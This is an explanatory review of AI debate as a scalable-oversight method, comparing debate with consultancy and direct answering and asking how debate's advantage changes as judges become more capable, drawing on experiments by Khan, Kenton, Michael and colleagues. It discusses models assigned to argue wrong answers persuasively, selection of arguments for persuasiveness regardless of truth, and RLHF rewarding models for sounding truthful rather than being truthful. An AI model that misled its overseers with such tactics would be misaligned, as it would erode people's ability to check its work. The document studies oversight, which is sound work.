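# How the advantage of AI debate changes as judges become more capable

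## What is debate's advantage, and how is it measured?

In AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable model, reads the arguments and picks one answer. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers usually measure debate's advantage as how much more often the judge is right after a debate than under some simpler arrangement. In some experiments this advantage is smaller when the judge is more capable, but in others there is no such pattern, or the weakest judges gain nothing. Researchers have also used "advantage" to mean several other quantities, which do not always rise or fall together.

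The need for such a method comes from how developers train current models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks a person can demonstrate from tasks a person can only assess, such as a backflip by a robot. On the hardest tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so the paper proposes adding a second model with an incentive to point it out.

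In their game, both models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example, the debaters are choosing a holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only the line of dispute that the debaters have picked out, rather than everything that bears on the choice, and can settle it once neither has anything to add. Irving and his co-authors stress that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their small test, the judge was an image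 classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### One question under each protocol

Most later experiments use questions with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. For example, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a short story is travelling together. One answer is that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other is that they see a chance to make money. The debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot.

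Under **direct answering**, the judge sees the question and the two answers and gets no help from another model. If the question is about a story the judge has never read, it can do little more than guess.

**Consultancy**, which Michael and his co-authors introduced as a baseline for debate, adds one model, the consultant. The experimenters tell it which answer to defend. A consultant defending the money answer might quote the grandfather's boast of having made a hundred million dollars. In some versions the judge can question the consultant before deciding whether to believe it. The consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, often because the experimenters run every question both ways. This is assigned consultancy, and "consultancy" alone means this version.

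In **open consultancy**, the model argues for the answer it would itself choose. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) obtained this condition by keeping only the assigned consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The term also has a stricter use, in which the model is also trained to make its choice and its justification as convincing as possible. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original proposal included this training, but neither team did it.

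In **double consultancy**, the judge sees two one-sided cases together, one for each answer. The judge now reads both the grandfather's boast and a passage in which another relative, Reba, plans a good-sized community with plenty of children. Neither consultant has seen the other's case, so neither replies to it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also includes double consultancy as a baseline alongside debate.

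**Debate** begins with the same two cases and lets each side answer the other. In the printed transcript, the missionary side dismisses the grandfather's remark as a personal grievance, and the money side replies that Reba was talking about having babies, not founding a colony. The difference in accuracy between debate and double consultancy therefore measures what refutation adds. In Arnesen et al.'s experiment, double consultancy closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, which suggests that most of debate's lead there came from showing the judge both sides.

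*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies **proposer-critic debate**, a variant in which the two models don't have to disagree. One model proposes its own answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. No model has to defend an answer it considers false. The matching baseline is open consultancy, the same procedure without the critic.

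### Two gains that can part ways

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge settles on the right answer. For assigned consultancy, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define it as the average of two figures, the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer and its accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong one. The gain of debate is then a subtraction:

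gain of debate = judge accuracy under debate − judge accuracy under the baseline

Debate's advantage is given in percentage points, and its meaning depends on the baseline. The gain over direct answering shows whether a judge does better with a debate than alone, and the gain over consultancy shows whether a judge does better hearing two opposed models than hearing one that may be dishonest.

These gains depend partly on the task. In a hidden-text task, such as the one about the travelling family, the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. In a shared-information task, such as a mathematics problem, the judge sees everything the debaters see and differs from them only in ability. Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds, which they call "extractive" and "closed" tasks, and found that debate's performance relative to direct answering differed between them.

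The figures in the following table are invented. They show how the two gains can move in opposite directions as the judge improves.

| Invented case | Direct answering | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy | Gain over direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, weaker judge | 50% | 52% | 70% | 18 points | 20 points |
| Hidden text, stronger judge | 52% | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 28 points |
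| Shared information, weaker judge | 60% | 55% | 70% | 15 points | 10 points |
| Shared information, stronger judge | 84% | 68% | 87% | 19 points | 3 points |

When the text is hidden from the judge, a more capable judge still scores near 50% when answering alone, but is better at seeing through a dishonest consultant. Debate's gain over consultancy therefore falls from 18 points to 10 as the judge improves, while its gain over direct answering rises from 20 to 28. When the information is shared, the stronger judge can solve most of the problems unaided, so the gain over direct answering falls, while the gain over consultancy rises. Either gain column alone would give a misleading picture of how the benefit of debate changes.

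Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of accuracy, which averages the judge's performance on correct answers with its performance on incorrect ones. They chose macro-F1 because judges in consultancy tend to agree with the proposer, and plain accuracy would reward a judge for always saying "correct" whenever most of the proposed answers were correct. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) have each judge answer before and after reading the debate, and use the first answer as the baseline. This is close to direct answering, but it also records each judge's starting belief.

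### Why assigned consultancy is a weak baseline

A judge who believes every consultant is right exactly when the consultant is right, which the design fixes at half the time. So complete trust scores 50%, the same as a coin, and so does complete distrust. To do better the judge has to believe honest consultants more often than dishonest ones. Let *t* be the share of cases in which the judge sides with a consultant who defends the right answer, and *f* the share in which it sides with one who defends the wrong answer. Then

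accuracy under assigned consultancy = ½*t* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*t* − *f*)

Model judges often start out agreeing with the consultant too readily. Arnesen et al. found that GPT-4-Turbo, before they trained it for judging, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. In a balanced design, where the consultant is honest half the time, a judge that agrees this often can be at most 78% accurate. Even if it always believes an honest consultant, it must also believe a dishonest one at least 44% of the time (*f* ≥ 0.44).

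Debate's lead over consultancy shrinks when judges get better at resisting dishonest consultants, even if their accuracy under debate stays the same. Suppose two judges both side with honest consultants 90% of the time. The first also believes 80% of dishonest consultants and scores 55%, while the second believes only half of them and scores 70%. If both judges score 80% under debate, debate's lead is 25 points for the first and 10 for the second. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, the consultancy baseline was 54% for model judges and 78% for human judges. The baseline also depends on the consultant's skill. The same team found that judges grew less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, and a consultant who won every time would bring any judge to exactly 50%.

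Kenton and colleagues themselves call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that finding that debate beats assigned consultancy amounts to finding that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. The comparison is therefore a useful but undemanding test of debate.

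There are still reasons to use consultancy. Michael and his co-authors designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a single unreliable expert tries to persuade a person who cannot check its claims. The even split between right and wrong answers gives consultancy the same starting odds as a debate. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use of a model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. In ordinary use, however, the model is not made to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and a model that chooses its own answer is usually right much more than half the time.

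Elasky and co-authors prefer open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, because making it defend an answer it would not endorse can leave the baseline "artificially weak". But a judge can score well in open consultancy by simply believing the consultant. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose the right answer on 88% of hidden-text questions and 84% of shared-information questions, so a judge who always believed it would match those scores without assessing anything. Pallavi Sudhir and co-authors call this policy OpenTrust and observe that it would beat any oversight protocol when judges are weak and models are strong and mostly truthful, although it provides no oversight. When debate scores lower than open consultancy, the reason may only be that judges deferred to a consultant who was usually right, and that deference would mislead them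 whenever the consultant was wrong.

Direct answering is also a biased baseline on hidden-text tasks. Debate shows the judge quotations that a judge working alone never sees, so part of any gain comes from the delivery of evidence. Pallavi Sudhir and co-authors would replace judge accuracy with the agent score difference. This is the log probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, minus the log probability the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that one. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The measure shows how much a model stands to gain from honesty, and it applies to any protocol. In a demonstration with 100 questions and a single judge model, debate scored higher than every alternative, and consultancy scored lower than the judge working alone. For debates with simultaneous turns and identical debaters,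 the new measure is equivalent to a form of judge score, so adopting it would mostly change the baselines.

### A better judge in which sense?

"More capable judge" can mean at least three things. A judge may be more *able*, meaning better at reasoning, reading arguments closely and spotting bad inferences. It may be better *informed*, because it has read the source or already knows the subject. Or it may be at a smaller *distance* from the debaters, meaning that they have few abilities and little knowledge that it lacks.

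Experiments that vary one of these often vary another along with it. Khan and colleagues cleanly separated information from ability, since their judges lacked the story but were "otherwise as capable" as the debaters, and GPT-4-Turbo served in both roles. In their main comparison, Kenton and colleagues used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for both debaters and varied the judge from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Each increase in the judge's ability therefore also narrowed its distance from the debaters, and on shared-information tasks the strongest judge had no distance left. If debate's gain shrinks as the judge improves, this comparison alone cannot show whether ability or distance is responsible.

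When the debaters change as well, a strong general-purpose judge can be much further below its debater in ability than a small model is, depending on the task and the debater. Elasky and his co-authors measured how often each of their models solved the problems alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the judge Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% and its debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%, a gap of 50 points. On programming problems, the judge Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 52.0% and its debater solved 65.2%, a gap of about 13 points. Carro and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater throughout, inferred from general benchmark rankings that the gap was largest for human judges and small open models and smallest for proprietary models. They acknowledge that these rankings are a limited measure.

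If debate adds less for a more capable judge, and the choice of baseline is not the cause, three explanations remain. There may be a ceiling effect, where the judge already scores so high under the baseline that it has little room to improve. The judge may also answer from its own knowledge, or from a belief it held before reading the arguments, so that the arguments have little influence on its verdict. Finally, the debaters may know no more than the judge, in which case debate has nothing to add, even if the judge has room to improve and reads the arguments closely.

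## Did stronger judges gain less when only the debaters could read the source?

Experiments between 2022 and 2024, in which judges answered questions about stories they had not properly read, raised the question of whether debate helps capable judges less. The answer depends on which judges are compared. In a 2024 paper by Khan and colleagues, people gained less from debate than a model did when the baseline was consultancy, but among model judges the stronger ones gained more. Differences in how well each judge resisted a dishonest consultant explain much of the disagreement.

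The experiments all used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Each question has four answers, and the experimenters kept the right one and a tempting wrong one. The stories suit a test of debate because their plots are invented, so judges can't rely on general knowledge, and because debaters have room to quote only a small part of each story.

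### Judges who could skim the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for one answer or the other. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three short quotations. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds to choose between the answers. During that time they could open the whole story, and clicking a quotation took them to its place in the text.

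The workers judged some questions with only the story, some with quotations added, and some with both quotations and arguments added. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the quotations, so adding the arguments didn't help further. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments, and those who had read them did no better than those who had ignored them.

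One possible reason was that the writers worked independently, so neither side answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a counter-argument to each argument. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the top 16 of 32 candidates, and allowed them five minutes for each judgement. These judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and the quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges abstained more often, the scores were 66.7% and 64.7%.

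Michael and colleagues suggest that one reason for the null results is that judges who can read part of the source depend less on what the debaters quote from it. The choice of baseline also matters. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add to quotations, while the experiments of 2023 and 2024 compared a whole debate, quotations included, with consultancy and in some cases with no help at all. The crowdworkers were more accurate with quotations and arguments than with the story alone, so the null results don't show that well-informed judges have no use for debate.

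The two experiments also show no trend from weaker to stronger judges. The arguments didn't help judges in either experiment, even though those in the two-turn experiment had passed a selection test and had more than three times as long for each question as the crowdworkers in the other experiment.

### Human judges with stronger and weaker debaters

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Between February and August 2023, they collected 413 debates and consultancies from 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The judge could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer on every turn, and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each further round. On average, a debate between two people revealed only 3.5% of the story. In 91% of debates, the judge's initial probability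 was between 45% and 55%, so a judge working alone would have been close to guessing.

When people argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a 10-point advantage for debate. When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no advantage.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters (127 characters versus 362), and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. Judges rated it 1.6 on a five-point scale for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for humans.

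GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a badly told lie clearly signaled to judges that the answer was wrong, whereas they always had some doubt about an honest consultant. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4's weakness at both debating and lying therefore lowered the score for debate and raised it for consultancy.

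The researchers add that they may not have worked hard enough on GPT-4's prompt. An early pilot by Khan and colleagues, in November 2023, gives this some support. The pilot also used a long-context version of GPT-4 with no extra selection of arguments, and its human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. The researchers' own 2023 sample was also small, with 87 AI debates and 76 AI consultancies. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 12 points in either direction, which does not quite exclude the 10-point lead seen with human debaters.

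The judges in all four conditions came from one pool, so the gain probably moved from 10 points to slightly below zero because the debaters differed. It is therefore hard to compare judges across experiments unless the debaters stay the same. The judges also varied in skill. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged, and everyone in the better half scored at least 90%. But those scores cover only debate, so we can't tell from them whether the better judges gained more or less from it.

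### People and a model on the same questions

Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024. The debaters were GPT-4-Turbo, which they considered the most capable model then available, and the judges were both models and people. They chose questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but that fewer than half of readers with limited time had.

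Debaters were prompted to present an opening case in the first of three rounds, critique the opponent in the second, and reply to the opponent's criticism in the third. Both debaters wrote at the same time in each round, seeing only the earlier rounds, and each argument was limited to 150 words. A consultant could write 300 words a round, so the judge read at most 900 words under either protocol.

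Debaters could mark a passage as a quotation, and a program searched for it in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. If the words matched exactly, the judge saw the passage labeled as verified. Any other quotation counted as unverified, and the judge was told not to trust it. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not find out.

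The debaters also used best-of-16 sampling, as did the consultants. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, rated how likely each version was to convince a judge. The highest-rated version went into the transcript, regardless of whether it was true.

The table compares the main results with those from 2023. Michael and his co-authors had no separate direct-answering condition, so two of their columns are empty.

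| Experiment | Judge | Debater or consultant | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy | Gain over direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% | 10 points | – |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% | −2 points | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 22 points | 28 points |
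| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | 10 points | 28 points |

In the 2024 results, people were more accurate than the model under every protocol. They scored 12 points higher than the model in debate, 12 points higher without help, and 24 points higher with a lone consultant. So debate's lead over direct answering was the same for both kinds of judge, but its lead over consultancy was less than half as large for people. For both, debate removed a little under half of the errors made in consultancy.

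With 54% accuracy in consultancy, the model accepted honest consultants only 8 percentage points more often than dishonest ones. For people, at 78%, the difference was 56 points. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from late 2024, a member of the team behind the 2023 experiments called the model judge "way too exploitable" and estimated that it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If that rate held in the main comparison, the judge accepted roughly 94% of honest consultants and 86% of dishonest ones. In that case, its consultancy score was barely better than if it had believed every consultant, and much of the 22-point gain reflects its credulity.

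Human judges made a different kind of mistake. Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong human verdicts in their main test. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. The judge had sided with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence in only 14%. In debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage. The most common cause of error in debate was that the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly, which happened in 67% of the mistaken debates.

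In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a course project, Fleming reran the published code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no best-of-16 selection. The judge answered 40% of questions correctly on its own and 82.5% after a debate. It believed 39 of the 40 honest consultants and 27 of the 40 dishonest ones. Those counts give a consultancy accuracy of 65%, 17.5 points below debate, although Fleming's table lists the average as 57.5%.

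The replication supports the findings that debate helps this judge and that the judge accepts consultants' claims too readily, but it is weak evidence for anything more exact. With 40 questions, the standard error on the unaided and debate scores is six to eight points, and the unaided score of 40% is below the average expected from guessing. The judge got 34 questions right after reading the story and 33 after reading the debates. Because the replication used only one judge model, it cannot show how the gain from debate changes as judges improve.

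### How far the human comparison can be trusted

Khan and colleagues tested people and the model on the same 47 questions in both consultancy and debate, so the gains of 10 and 22 points are reasonably comparable. However, the 12-point difference between them amounts to fewer than six questions.

The human score without help is less reliable because it comes from a separate test in January 2024 on 24 other questions. Neither people nor the model had seen the stories, so people's 60% may reflect the wording of those questions more than better reasoning. If people had scored 48%, like the model, their gain from debate over direct answering would have been 40 points. The finding that this gain was 28 points for both kinds of judge is therefore much less secure than the finding that debate's gain over consultancy was smaller for people.

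The human judges also differed from the model in more than ability. The researchers recruited 30 workers and had them practice for a week on 24 easier questions, showing them the right answer each time. After another test, they kept the 21 who explained their choices well and whose verdicts agreed most with the other workers'. These judges then played a game that trains people to state their confidence accurately. In half of the conditions they could question the debaters between rounds, but this did not change their accuracy in debate.

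The model judge had no such training, and its apparent ability depended on its prompt. With an early prompt, it gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones, and it began to discount the unverified ones only after the researchers rewrote the instructions. Comparing trained people with a prompted model does not show how much of the difference in gain comes from capability rather than from practice or a model's tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. It does show that a judge can be more accurate under every protocol and still have a smaller lead for debate over consultancy.

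Much of the gain over direct answering may come from the quotations. Khan and colleagues tested debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately with quotations alone and least accurately with arguments alone, because the debater with the wrong answer could mislead more easily in free prose. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. This fits what Parrish and colleagues found with crowdworkers.

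Opposing debaters chose those quotations, so a debate of quotations alone differs from a neutral summary of the story. But any judge who can read them gets some benefit from the evidence, which could help explain why the gain over direct answering looked similar for people and for the model.

### Four model judges on identical transcripts

A better test of judge ability is to change only the judge. In January 2024 Khan and colleagues did this on 400 questions. Their judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral. Every judge read the same transcripts from GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants, and none could see the story.

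In the paper's plot of judge accuracy, debate beat consultancy for every judge model. Accuracy under debate rose clearly with the strength of the judge, while accuracy under consultancy hardly improved, so debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for stronger judges. This is the opposite of what the comparison between people and GPT-4-Turbo suggests. The larger set contained different questions, but their difficulty may matter little. In later work with trained debaters, Arnesen and colleagues found that debate had the same nine-point lead over consultancy on easy questions as on hard ones.

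The researchers also report a measure called performance gap recovered. It takes the distance between a judge's accuracy with no help and its accuracy when it can read the story, and gives the share of that distance that a protocol covers:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy under the protocol − accuracy with no help) ÷ (accuracy with the story − accuracy with no help)

In the main comparison, the judge model scored 48% with no help, 75.6% with debate and 92.5% with the story. Debate recovered 27.6 points of the 44.5-point gap between no help and the story, or about 62%, while consultancy recovered 6 points, or about 13%. Across the judge models, debate's advantage on this measure grew as the judges became more capable, and the share that consultancy recovered fell.

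It is less clear how the gain over direct answering changed. The baseline scores also rose with the strength of the judge, so this gain may not have widened as much as the gain over consultancy did. Dividing by the gap also complicates comparisons between judges. If two judges each gain 20 points from debate, the one with the smaller gap will appear to have recovered more. The measure shows how close debate brings a judge to reading the story, not how many more questions debate lets it answer.

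Looking at consultancy separately reconciles the two trends. More capable model judges made better use of debates but were little better at resisting a dishonest consultant, so debate's advantage grew. The human judges could resist a dishonest consultant, and consultancy caught up with debate. Debate's advantage may therefore grow if judges get better at weighing two opposed cases, but shrink if they get better at doubting a single speaker.

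Debate also helped GPT-4-Turbo a great deal when it judged copies of itself, because the debaters had the story and it did not. Debate can therefore help even when the debaters are no more capable than the judge. But as in the main comparison by Kenton and colleagues, a stronger judge was also closer to the debaters in ability, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the smaller gap.

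When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times and took the majority verdict, its accuracy rose by 4 points in debate and fell by up to half a point in consultancy, which increased debate's advantage. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few worked examples raised its accuracy in debate by about 6 points, but GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse. Combining the verdicts of several people raised their accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and improved it in consultancy as well. People probably benefited in consultancy when GPT-4-Turbo didn't because different people make different mistakes, while the same persuasive consultant tends to fool one model repeatedly.

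Weaker models also struggled with the form of a debate. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most likely to change its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, which suggests that it was sometimes guessing. In a test of debates with up to six rounds, its accuracy fell markedly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. Consultancy became more accurate with extra rounds, perhaps because asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. For the weaker judge, then, debate did worse relative to consultancy in long exchanges.

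These four models cover a narrow range of ability, and all date from 2023. Kenton and colleagues later tried other judges, including the much smaller Gemma 7B, on the same kind of hidden-text task. Even so, the 2024 results count against a general rule that stronger judges gain less.

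## What happens when the judge sees everything the debaters see?

When the judge has the same information as the debaters, debate's gain over direct answering can rise and then fall as the judge improves. This happened in the experiment that varied the judge most directly, run by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The weakest of four judge models did worse with a debate than alone, one of the two middling models did better, and the strongest did worse. Debate also beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task they tried.

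### Nine tasks and four judges

Before Kenton and colleagues' study, researchers had mostly made judges weaker than debaters by hiding a story from them. Kenton and colleagues expected very advanced AI to surpass people in reasoning and factual knowledge as well as access to information, so they added tasks in which the judge sees the same information as the debaters. They used 128 questions for each of the study's nine tasks, and the judge chose between one right and one wrong answer to each question.

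| Task | What the questions are about | What the judge cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Facts in Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard science | An expert's explanation of the right answer |
| GPQA | Very hard science | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Matters on which models tend to repeat common falsehoods | Nothing |
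| GSM8KQA | School mathematics, with two short programs as the answers | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Logic, with two chains of reasoning as the answers | Nothing |
| MMMU | College subjects, with images | Nothing |

In PrOntoQA, for example, the judge reads a set of statements such as "Fae is a cat" and must decide whether a conclusion about Fae follows. The researchers made the wrong answer by copying the correct chain of reasoning and swapping "is" and "is not". A judge can spot the error by reading carefully, without any outside knowledge.

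Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Debates followed the three-round format that Khan and colleagues used, but each debater wrote four versions of each turn instead of 16, and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. The judge then answered without writing out any reasoning.

Across the tasks, Gemma 7B was the worst judge and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the best. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equally good, so the four models cover only three levels of ability.

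### From the weakest judge to the strongest

To compare two protocols, the researchers randomly swapped a judge's results on the same questions between the protocols 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the observed one. They counted a difference as significant if this share was below 5%.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, information shared |
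|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the shared-information tasks, Gemma 7B answered more accurately alone than after reading a debate between two much stronger models. Kenton and colleagues think it was too weak to learn much from the arguments. GPT-3.5 gained from debate, while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear effect. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with a debate than alone. The researchers point out that it was judging copies of itself with the same information, so it had no stronger party to learn from.

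They therefore treat GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the best guide to how debate would work for oversight, and conclude that its benefit over direct answering was small or absent. That focus is reasonable for judging whether a weak judge can supervise a strong model. But to see how debate's gain changes with the judge's capability, the results for the weakest and strongest judges matter as much as those for the two in between.

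The strongest judge probably scored about 84% without help, since the same model chose the right answer that often as an open consultant on these tasks. Debate therefore lowered a score that was already fairly high, though not close to perfect.

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so MMMU has a single judge and can't show a trend across judges. The difference between debate and direct answering was not significant (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy as significantly worse than debate on this task in their main text, but their appendix excludes this comparison from its list of significant differences. With 128 questions and one judge, the image result is weak evidence.

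Debate's lead over consultancy on the other tasks was new evidence, because earlier experiments had found such a lead only when some text was hidden from the judge. A capable judge can sometimes detect a dishonest consultant by asking questions. In one example, the consultant claims that a program first beat a professional Go player in 1996. Gemini Pro 1.5, as judge, asks for the names of the program and the player. The consultant names a program from the 1990s but no opponent, and the judge rejects the claim. Over many questions, though, judges still did better when a second model argued the other side.

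### The same judges when a text was hidden

On the three hidden-text tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than when it answered without the text. Stronger judges also tended to be more accurate under every protocol, as Khan and colleagues had found with other models on QuALITY alone.

The result for Gemma 7B is more surprising, because debate gave it passages it could not otherwise see. It still did no better than it did alone, and in discussing the other tasks the researchers imply that it did worse. Yet all four judges, including Gemma 7B, scored highest when they could read the text themselves. Gemma 7B could find an answer in a long article but not in a debate between two models quoting it, so it seems to have had trouble following the debate rather than understanding the subject.

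As a judge, Gemini Pro 1.5 benefited from debates between copies of itself when the copies had a text that it lacked, but it did worse with debate than without it when they had no extra information. Since the model benefited in the first case, a general inability to judge debates cannot by itself explain the loss in the second.

A judge may already know the answer even when the text is hidden. One BoolQ question asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters rely on the same sentence, which says the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One argues that this makes the cystic duct part of the same structure, and the other argues that the sentence describes two separate ducts. A judge that knows some anatomy can answer without either argument. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models know much more about BoolQ's subjects than about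 QuALITY's invented stories, which would make quotations less useful on BoolQ.

### How much four models can show

The rise in the middle is the least certain part of the pattern because it depends on one judge, GPT-3.5, with a p-value of 0.037. The researchers made the same comparison for four judges, and a common correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

The effect is also likely to be small. The five shared-information tasks without images have 640 questions in total. If debate changed GPT-3.5's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong on a quarter of them, a net gain of about four percentage points would be enough to give a p-value near 0.037.

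The results also don't show that GPT-3.5 gained more than Gemini Pro 1.0. Only one of the two gains was significant at the 5% level, but that doesn't test whether the gains differ from each other. The two models judged about equally well overall, so ability probably wouldn't explain any difference in their gains. GPT-3.5 was the only judge from a different developer than the debaters, so it might have benefited more from their arguments. Gemini Pro 1.0 had also written the right and wrong programs for the mathematics task, which could have made those mistakes harder for it to detect.

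The losses at the two ends are clearer evidence that the benefit of debate does not decline steadily as judges become more capable. If it did, Gemma 7B should have gained the most, but it was the only judge that gained nothing on either kind of task. A judge apparently needs some minimum skill before it can use a debate. Four models are too few to show where that minimum lies, or where above it the benefit starts to fall.

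### What the judges did with the arguments

Kenton and colleagues told the judges to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of the arguments before giving a verdict. Accuracy either fell or did not change significantly, even though asking a model to reason step by step often improves its answers. Their untested hypothesis is that a weaker judge that works out its own reasoning then disregards the debaters' reasoning, which may be better.

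Showing the judges six worked examples did not consistently help either. Gemma 7B stopped giving usable answers to debates on QuALITY, GPQA-extractive and GSM8KQA. After reading some of the transcripts, the researchers suspect the added length was to blame, since the model failed to put its answer in the required form or wrote nonsense. This fits the view that the weakest judge struggled with the format, but it is not direct evidence about the main results, where the judges saw no worked examples and rarely gave invalid answers.

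Adding two rounds of criticism and reply to a one-round debate did not significantly change the judges' accuracy. When both sides write at the same time, a one-round debate is close to double consultancy, so any benefit in these experiments seems to have come mainly from hearing a case for each answer. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate, but add that models trained to debate might make better use of the later rounds.

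Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts made debaters more likely to win but did not make judges much more accurate. Letting one debater answer the other within a round also had no significant effect. Judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than under the other protocols. Showing each question in both orders made their scores less variable without raising the average.

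The researchers read 24 debates that the strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had misjudged, half from PrOntoQA, a logic dataset, and half from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge had made a logical error, and in the other the debating was poor. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge failed to act on that criticism.

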